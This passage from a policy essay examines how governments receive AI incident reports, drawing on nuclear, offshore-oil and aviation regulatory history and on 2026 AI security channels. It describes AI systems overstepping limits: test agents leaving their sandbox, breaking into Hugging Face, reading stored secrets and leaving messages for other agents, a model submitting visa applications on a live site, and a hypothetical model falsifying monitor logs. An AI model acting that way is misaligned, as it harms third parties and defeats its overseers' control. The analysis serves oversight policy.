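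A suspension requires a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found the falsified logs might conclude that the model was evading control but be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the published outline, the evaluator would then have no duty to tell the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

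The split between the institute and the regulator would work better with a lower threshold for passing on information. The institute could send the regulator every finding that a model had deceived its developer or acted outside its permissions, while the regulator kept a higher standard for ordering a suspension. Most findings would lead to a question or a warning, and the regulator would learn about problems before having to go to court.

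### Would companies still share freely?

Developers give the institutes access partly because testing helps them find faults before customers do, and partly because the institutes cannot punish them for what they find. If the institutes passed every finding to an enforcement agency, a developer's lawyers would want to approve each conversation. Engineers who now mention an odd result over the phone might wait until they could explain it. The US Federal Aviation Administration had NASA collect its voluntary safety reports to avoid this problem.

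There is some evidence that companies will report to a government that has power over them. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer writes that the company itself reported the episode to the government. Four months earlier, according to CNA, the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which evidently did not deter it from reporting. But this is only one company, it has long campaigned for AI regulation, and officials might have found the applications on the government website anyway.

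A government could preserve much of companies' current frankness with the institute by treating incident reports differently from information volunteered during testing. The law could require companies to send serious incident reports to the regulator and the institute at the same time, so that the institute would not have to report companies to the regulator. Information volunteered during testing would stay with the institute unless it revealed a serious danger. The law could also bar regulators from using this information to penalise the company, as CIRCIA does for cyber reports.

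That promise would be hard to believe in the United States at the moment. A developer in a dispute with the administration would have to trust that its candid account of a near miss would stay with the centre's engineers, even though the White House has asked those engineers to report to it. A statute forbidding the centre to pass the account on for other purposes would be more reliable than an assurance from its acting director, since the centre has already lost two directors this year.

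## Agencies that promote an industry and police its safety

The American AI centre and the British AI institute both belong to departments that are supposed to help the technology industry grow. Acting on an incident report could slow the growth their ministers have promised. Governments have previously made a single agency responsible for both promotion and safety in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation, and inquiries after accidents have shown how those agencies handled the warnings they received.

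The conflict does not require anyone to be corrupt. It tends to build up in three steps:

1. Politicians give the agency goals they can count, such as reactors built or drilling leases sold. Nobody can count the accidents that safety rules prevented.
2. The agency's staff depend on companies to meet those goals, and often for technical information as well. An official who presses a company too hard may lose its cooperation.
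3. A report arrives that casts doubt on something the agency has approved, paid for or praised. Publishing it would embarrass the agency, so staff commission another study, call the problem minor or keep the report to themselves.

Each choice can be defensible, because early warnings are usually uncertain and another study may well be a good idea. But the office that decides whether a warning justifies a delay will also get the blame for it.

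### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of making nuclear weapons, encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations, and protecting the public from those stations. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, says these jobs were in many respects both inseparable and incompatible. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that unnecessary regulation would stop nuclear power, which he saw as a great benefit to mankind, before it got started.

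An official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, describes an early test. In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers told it privately that they lacked enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

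Congress learned of the advisers' doubts only because another commissioner mentioned them at a hearing. The AEC offered its congressional overseers a copy of the advisers' report if they would keep it confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor. One of the three explained that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay a very important programme. (In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.)

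The congressional committee overseeing the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its staff whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, a 1957 law made the AEC's safety advisers a permanent body and required the AEC to publish their reports on licence applications. The AEC disliked this requirement but accepted it because the same law provided the accident insurance that reactor builders wanted.

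The publication rule did not cover the AEC's own research. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The model differed a good deal from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional overseers while a task force considered what to do.

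The tests came at an awkward time for the AEC, when power companies and Congress wanted faster licensing and the agency's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder projects. When news of the tests came out, it probably damaged the agency more than early disclosure would have. The AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings, at which its own experts disagreed publicly.

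James Schlesinger, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the industry in 1971 not to expect the agency to fight its political battles. Critics still distrusted the AEC, and in 1974 Congress split it in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over development. Both began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Safety was one motive for the split, but after the Arab oil embargo Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would approve reactors faster.

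#### Reports nobody put together

In March 1979, four years after the split, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A stuck valve was letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle.

The NRC already had a report of a similar mistake by operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, who had interrupted emergency cooling in September 1977. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the NRC's published account classed the event as a valve malfunction and omitted the operators' actions. An NRC inspector raised the issue in 1978 but made no progress for about five months. He then went directly to two NRC commissioners, who took him seriously, but they met him only a week before the accident.

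Power companies had to report important events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC had no formal way of reviewing the reports. It relied on individual staff to remember earlier events and notice a pattern. The Kemeny Commission also found that companies had a financial reason to leave problems out of their reports, since disclosing them might lead to expensive new rules. One NRC commissioner said the agency was still basically geared to "trying to nurture a growing industry".

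The inquiry found some of the old promotional attitude in the new agency, the NRC. But poor organisation explains the Davis-Besse failure at least as well. Congress had removed the duty to promote nuclear power without making anyone responsible for comparing the incident reports. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to do that, which was a more direct remedy.

The NRC history concludes that the split still made it harder for development goals to override safety judgments, because the new agency had the final say on them. The NRC (2014) also credited the split with making oversight credible, though the agency is not a neutral judge of its own creation.

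Congress can also restore growth goals to a safety agency without merging it with the agency that promotes the industry. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, including the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order by President Trump. The Act told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The change may be sensible if the NRC has become too slow, but it gives the safety agency part of the promoter's goal again.

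### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had an even more obvious reason to want growth, because it collected the government's offshore oil revenue, including royalties. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to expand drilling, according to Grossman (2011). It also leased the seabed and inspected the rigs.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster wrote, in a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The commission also found that MMS lacked technical expertise and adequate rules. According to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation, the agency's funding had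 stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. A well-funded MMS might have done better even with its conflict of interest, so the disaster does not show how much harm the conflict did by itself.

The clearest evidence about incident reports dates from 2003, when the Minerals Management Service (MMS) wanted companies to report every unintended release of gas, because even a small leak can cause an explosion. The industry objected to the burden, the White House also opposed the plan, and the final rule covered fewer releases. People outside the agency had kept its staff from getting the warnings they asked for. The same could have happened to an agency whose only job was safety.

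Some field staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) were too friendly with the oil and gas industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found that one MMS inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department gave revenue collection to one office, leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling had recommended a new, independent agency for safety and environmental review. The safety bureau had its own director and staff but answered to the same Interior Secretary as the leasing bureau, so a secretary who wanted more drilling could still pressure both.

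The safety bureau found a good way to collect reports of near misses. It arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which neither leases seabed nor punishes oil companies, to receive them in confidence, much as NASA does in aviation. But in 2016 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the safety bureau's reorganisation had done little to fix long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

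It is hard to say whether the separation made drilling safer. No American spill since Deepwater Horizon has been as large, but spills of that size are so rare that fifteen years without one would be unsurprising under either arrangement.

In July 2026 the Interior Department reunited its offshore leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, under an order signed by Secretary Doug Burgum (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Officials say that the merger will reduce duplication and leave existing protections unchanged (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), sees the merger as a long-discussed attempt at efficiency, not a response to pressure from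 oil companies.

Senior Democrats have asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight (Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The fall in staff may matter as much as the merger. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the two bureaus together once had 1,500 full-time employees and now have about 1,000, and that a proposal would cut the number to 874. The new agency will also have to oversee more oil leases and the country's first offshore mining industry.

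### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan put its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Soon after it opened in 2001, NISA inherited a report from an engineer who had inspected reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. He had told the ministry that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was concealing damage. Officials revealed his identity to TEPCO, and the public did not hear about the case until 2002. TEPCO then admitted falsifying inspection records, and several of its senior executives resigned. Other potential whistleblowers would have seen that the ministry might reveal their names to the company they reported.

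By 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami rising above ground level at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all power to the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, well above the plant's defences. TEPCO treated the figure as needing further study and did not give it to NISA until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

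An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that NISA had known TEPCO was doing too little about tsunamis but had not ordered it to act. TEPCO chose to keep the 2008 calculation among its own staff, so a more independent regulator might not have seen it either. But such a regulator would have had less reason to leave the general problem unresolved for five years.

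In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It attached the new body to the environment ministry, gave it commissioners who act independently, and restricted its staff from moving back to the departments that promote nuclear power. Without that restriction, officials who expected to return to the industry ministry would hesitate to displease it, even while working under a different ministry.

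In November 2024 the new authority rejected an application to restart a reactor at the Tsuruga plant because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the rules introduced after Fukushima. During the review, it found that the plant's owner had rewritten geological data in the application. A separate authority still depends on what companies tell it, but this one had staff who compared the documents and a reason to care when they differed.

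### Aviation: changing the law but not the agency

The United States tried a less drastic remedy in aviation. The FAA was responsible for both promoting air travel and keeping it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress cut back the promotional duty and made clear that safety came first. Congress did not split up the agency, and its staff continued to work with the same manufacturers.

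Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data caused a new flight-control system to push their noses down. Investigators for the House majority blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). They also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

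The FAA still depended on Boeing after Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's mission. It let Boeing employees do much of its safety checking because it did not have enough engineers to do it all itself. Those employees knew the aircraft best, but Boeing paid them and wanted the aircraft approved on time.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, because the agency judged that new instructions to pilots would control the risk in the meantime. The second crash came three months later. The public did not see the estimate until the end of 2019.

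The committee's Republicans did not endorse the investigation's report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The 737 MAX case is also not a clear test of the 1996 law, because flying on American airlines became much safer over those two decades and nobody can know whether the FAA would have been weaker with its old mandate. The case shows that staff can defer to a company even when their agency no longer has a legal duty to promote its industry.

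These histories are biased because inquiries study agencies after disasters, and so reveal little about agencies that mixed promotion with safety and avoided one. They are evidence of what can go wrong at a combined agency, and of how long it can go on before anyone outside notices, but they don't establish that every combined agency hides reports.

### How the conflict could affect AI bodies

The US centre is probably the most exposed to conflict between promoting AI and policing its safety. Its parent, the Commerce Department, has run a programme to export American AI since 2025, and the centre depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

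Suppose a developer tells the centre that its model sometimes falsifies the logs its monitors read. The Commerce Department is helping the developer sell that model to a foreign government, which will decide next month. The centre's staff could publish a warning, but the sale might collapse and the developer might be less open about its next model. They could instead decide that the result needs another round of tests, which would take six weeks. Nobody would have to order them to wait, and each could honestly believe that more testing was the careful choice.

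Critics quoted by the Associated Press similarly fear that the White House will interfere with the centre's findings. The centre has stopped publishing safety assessments, as one would expect if promoting the industry conflicted with policing its safety. But the turnover of directors could also explain that decision, and nobody has shown that export policy was the reason.

British ministers have openly linked the institute's work to growth. In February 2025 they used one press release, with "unleash growth" in its title, to announce the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. An incident report about Anthropic's models could therefore embarrass the government as a customer as well as a promoter. However, the institute named Anthropic's model in its frank account of its own July 2026 accident. This is better evidence of candour than a promise, though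 the accident did not threaten any product the government had promoted.

The EU's AI Office is the closest to the old AEC, because it both encourages companies to use AI and has legal powers over the developers. Some of its units work on safety and compliance, while others support research and adoption. It may help that most developers of the largest models are American, so the European Commission can be strict with them without hurting a leading European company. The Commission would face a harder choice if a report concerned a European developer it had supported with public money, or a model that it had encouraged thousands of European companies to build products on.

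The EU's July 2026 changes also left the AI Office with fewer outside checks. When the Office shares a report with a national authority, that authority can ask why the Office hasn't acted on it, but the Office now has to share some reports with only one national authority.

#### Expertise and trust

The main argument for still using an agency that promotes the industry is that it already has staff and industry contacts, which is partly why Croxton and colleagues chose NIST for their hub. A new body might spend years hiring engineers while companies decided whether to trust it, and incident reports would go unread in the meantime.

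Congressional staff made a similar argument in the 1950s, and they may have been right that a separate nuclear regulator could not have found enough qualified people. But the AEC kept both promoting and regulating nuclear power for another 17 years after Congress chose the milder reforms of 1957. A temporary arrangement gives the agency's staff, its minister and the industry reasons to keep it, so a government that first sends incident reports to an agency that promotes the industry should probably set a date for moving them elsewhere.

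Companies' trust in an agency that promotes their industry is a weaker reason to send it reports of serious incidents than reports of near misses. If a company's product has badly hurt someone and the company expects the agency to be gentle, that is a reason to send the report to another body as well. The safety bureau for offshore oil addressed part of this problem by having a statistics agency collect near-miss reports while the bureau kept its enforcement powers.

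The simplest safeguard for AI is to send every serious incident report to two bodies at once, as Illinois will do with its emergency agency and Attorney General. The second body should be outside the department that promotes AI and have staff whose job is to read and compare the reports. Without such staff, a warning could go unread in two offices, as the Davis-Besse warning did in one. The department that promotes AI could still test the model and advise on the cause, but it could no longer decide alone that a report was too uncertain to pass on.

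## National security channels for weapons-relevant capabilities

Sending a report to two bodies is a sensible safeguard when it describes a faulty triage tool, but riskier when it explains how a model could help someone make a weapon, because any extra reader could leak it. Developers test their most advanced models for such abilities before release. In the United States, most of the officials best able to judge the results work on national security, and much of what they learn stays secret.

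### A warning before anything has happened

Suppose biologists at a developer ask an unreleased model to help them grow a dangerous virus. The model solves a laboratory problem that usually takes an experienced virologist months, and the biologists conclude that a determined student could now do the same. Nobody has fallen ill, so this is at most a hazard in the OECD's terms. It is also not a critical safety incident under the three American state laws.

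The federal government's new voluntary guidance does not cover the biologists' case either, because their model did what they asked. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise their operator's controls.

The finding is also hard to report safely. To check it, the receiver needs the model's answers, which may amount to instructions for growing the virus. If the company leaves them out, the receiver has to trust the company's account.

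Nuclear findings raise a legal problem as well. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A model that worked out a secret detail of a warhead might therefore put classified information on a company's ordinary computers. (The rule's reach over private citizens is unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.)

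Chemistry and biology have no equivalent rule. The general classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's own discovery about a virus is not automatically secret, though an official's assessment of it may be classified.

Cyber findings are the easiest to act on, because software makers can often repair the flaws that a model exploits. Government and industry have established ways to share warnings about cyberattacks but none for biological findings, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. Such channels matter more for biological findings, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software update and vaccine makers therefore need more warning.

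### Who in Washington can read the report

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains American nuclear weapons. Its staff know which of a model's answers are both correct and secret, but a company's own testers usually do not, and NNSA cannot simply tell them.

Anthropic and NNSA found a way for the company to protect its product without learning how to build a bomb. NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's staff could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In 2025 the company reported that the filter was about 96% accurate in early tests.

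In November 2024, the American AI safety institute, now called CAISI, set up a group to test AI for a wider range of threats, named TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its first members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and included the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. If the developer in the example took its finding to CAISI, the centre could ask a government virologist to look at it. But CAISI cannot require a company to bring it anything.

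The NSA got a larger role in June 2026, under the President's order on access to models before release. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access. The virus finding would not count towards this designation, because the test measures only cyber capabilities.

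The order also created a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse does not collect reports on what AI models can do.

Taking part is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes significant new government machinery behind the order. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) says the order may change how developers and security agencies deal with each other. A company that hopes for government contracts may not feel entirely free to refuse.

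The FBI is the obvious agency to receive a report when the concern is a particular person, because it can investigate that person, which NNSA and CAISSI are not set up to do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported shutting down several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A scientist whose account is closed may still have a laboratory and access to another company's chatbot.

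In November the Justice Department announced an AI task force whose members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main job as coordinating the department's AI cases. It can recommend priorities for prosecutors, but the memorandum that created it does not require companies to report anything.

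| Channel | Best suited to | Does a developer have to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Nuclear weapons knowledge | No |
| CAISSI and TRAINS | Testing for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks | No |
| NSA, under the June 2026 order | Cyber capabilities before release | No |
| FBI | People who may be planning an attack | Usually not, but a call to the FBI can satisfy the state laws' 24-hour rule |

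### The reporting duty of 2023

Developers briefly had a federal duty to report. President Biden's October 2023 order imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

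President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department how they protected their models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests, including tests of whether the models could help people make biological weapons. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

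Quarterly reporting would have worked better for routine test results than for an alarming discovery, which might have gone unreported for weeks. But the earlier order did give the government a right to the information, unlike the June 2026 order.

### Warning the people who can build a defence

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for reporting dual-use capabilities to people who can prepare for them. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for harm or for good. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers who exploit those flaws and defenders who fix them.

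The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. The proposed system would work in a similar way:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, discovers a worrying capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator in government.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger.
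4. Working groups, each led by an agency that Congress has chosen for that kind of threat, organise the response.

In the virus example, the coordinator could alert the health department and the companies that make DNA to order. Without needing the model's laboratory advice, the health department could check whether existing tests detect the virus, and the DNA companies could look more closely at orders for its genes.

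The fourth step deals with a problem that the Federation of American Scientists identified in a memo on the plan, which is that no agency is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats. Without clear responsibility, the health department and the Pentagon could both read the warning and each assume that the other was dealing with it.

IAPS's summary of its own proposal, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, suggests BIS as the coordinator. Congress would fund it and require developers of advanced models to report the results of their dual-use tests. BIS was a plausible choice in 2024 because it was already preparing to collect reports under Biden's order. It also knows which equipment and materials weapon-makers need, because it restricts exports of them.

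One drawback is that its parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes exports of American AI. Representative Moran's draft bill has the same weakness because it would also have the Commerce Department receive the reports.

A coordinator also cannot fix a capability the way a software maker fixes a flaw. It can only give others time to prepare, and how much time depends on when the developer releases the model. If the DNA companies need three months to update their checks and the release is three weeks away, somebody has to ask the developer to wait. The coordinator would need the power to require a delay, or at least quick access to someone who has it.

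Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center to send reports of AI flaws to the people affected. This would suit more ordinary problems that many companies can safely discuss, such as a chatbot giving bad mental health advice. Findings about weapons-relevant capabilities would need fewer readers and more secure computers.

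### Two announcements in 2026

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserves the level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

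OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted Astra for government review and that the process had been "productive", CBS News reported. The NSA decides which models the June order covers, so its officials presumably saw some of the results. If they first heard of the danger on 7 August, they had 27 days before the first customers got the model, but they may well have known earlier.

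The order did not require OpenAI to submit Astra, and neither the company nor the government has to publish the results of the review. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the review framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials asked OpenAI to change anything.

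#### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, reached the first of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known types of weapon. A higher threshold covers new types.

The June order did not fit this finding well because its test covers cyber capabilities. Anthropic could have informed officials through its voluntary testing agreement with CAISI, but the order did not require it to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Under that rule, Cal OES can read the summary when it becomes public.

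The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, may be the firmest commitment either company has made to inform a government. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on a model's most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, by the time they put the model on the EU market. They may leave out only what their own countries' national security laws require them to withhold. An American developer can therefore be required to report its tests for weapons-relevant capabilities to European officials without having to report them to the US government.

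### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by the President and the heads of six technology companies, did not change that. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, and an outside auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company must also appoint an independent committee of its own board to "oversee and receive reports" from the teams and auditors. The accord names no recipient outside the company.

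A board committee can make sure that engineers' warnings reach the company's leaders, and it can delay a release. But it has no access to virologists at a national laboratory, and the accord does not require it to notify anyone who does. The signatories did accept that it might later make sense to turn their commitments into law.

The Super Intelligence Force, which the President announced on 4 October, is a more likely receiver. Its charter tells it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The reporting system that Emil Michael is designing should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, explains.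 (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.)

The Force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but its first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, said the Force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has 120 days from that first meeting, until 12 February 2027, to make recommendations.

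The categories announced so far fit weapons findings badly. They cover a customer jailbreaking a released model to learn how to grow a virus, but not the company's own biologists discovering the same ability before release, when a warning would be most useful, because no breach, hack or jailbreak has occurred. The Force may still add such findings, since it has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers that will cover biosecurity.

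Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, so the Force should have no trouble handling secrets. Companies may worry more about the Force's ties to agencies that can take them to court. Andrew Ferguson, another of its four leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and the Justice Department's main contact with the Force is the department's own task force. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which shows what engineers knew and when, can be as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. CIRCIA limits how regulators can use reports of cyber incidents, but the Force has announced no such protection.

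For now, a developer can report incidents to several government bodies. The October guidance asks companies to meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and to share details of control incidents and near misses voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Force also wants to hear about incidents. A company that had already reported to one of these bodies could reasonably think it had informed the government.

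### Who misses the warning

Secrecy keeps dangerous instructions away from people who would use them and prevents foreign spies from learning which company's weights are most worth stealing. It also lets developers discuss a half-understood result with experts without alarming the public.

Keeping a finding within national security channels can harm people outside them. Suppose the NSA and a national laboratory learn that a virus has become easier to make, and both handle the finding well. Six months later, patients with an unusual fever arrive at a county hospital in Ohio. The doctors there do not know about the finding, so they test for influenza and send the patients home. The county health officer probably has no security clearance, and the officials who know about the finding may never have considered whom to call in Ohio.

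State officials could be in the same position. SB 53 requires Cal OES to consider national security before it passes reports on, but federal officials who receive a weapons-related finding have no similar duty to consider whether California needs it.

Foreign governments are even harder to warn. Sharing classified information with them requires permission and often a formal agreement, and the rules for nuclear weapons data are stricter than most. The United States would probably warn Britain quickly because the two are close intelligence partners, but it might not warn Brazil or Indonesia as quickly, even though a virus would reach them just as easily.

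Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from pointing out what reviewers miss in a model's test results. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group that has asked the White House to publish its framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Aspen Digital argues that a government can publish the rules for early access to models, such as who is eligible, without revealing sensitive technical details. The White House could similarly name the office that receives reports of biological findings and the agencies that office must consider warning.

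The findings could go out in two versions. A few cleared experts would get the full report, including the model's answers. Health departments, hospitals and foreign governments would get a short warning that said what to look for but not how the model had helped. NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic warning signs but withheld the weapons secrets behind them. The warning could also carry the standard colour codes that cybersecurity agencies use to show how widely a recipient may share a document, so the Ohio health officer would know whether she could forward it to her hospitals.

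Somebody has to be responsible for writing the short version, or a busy agency will put it off. A deadline would help, such as requiring the coordinator to warn health departments within a week unless a named official records a reason to wait. Waiting would sometimes be justified, because an attacker could learn which virus to try from its name alone. In those cases, officials could still ask hospitals to test patients with unusual fevers for a dozen viruses, without saying which one worried them.

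## The 2026 agent intrusions: incidents no receiver was owed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI announced its role the day after it linked the intrusion to its agents, but no law in force at the time clearly required it to tell a government body. In June, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and the Australian government learned of it twelve weeks later.

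### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the intrusion, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them.

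Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI gives most of the dates below. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
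|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords online and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has stopped the intrusion itself, discloses it |
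| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

The Next Web reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including the login details for the tool that had raised the June alert.

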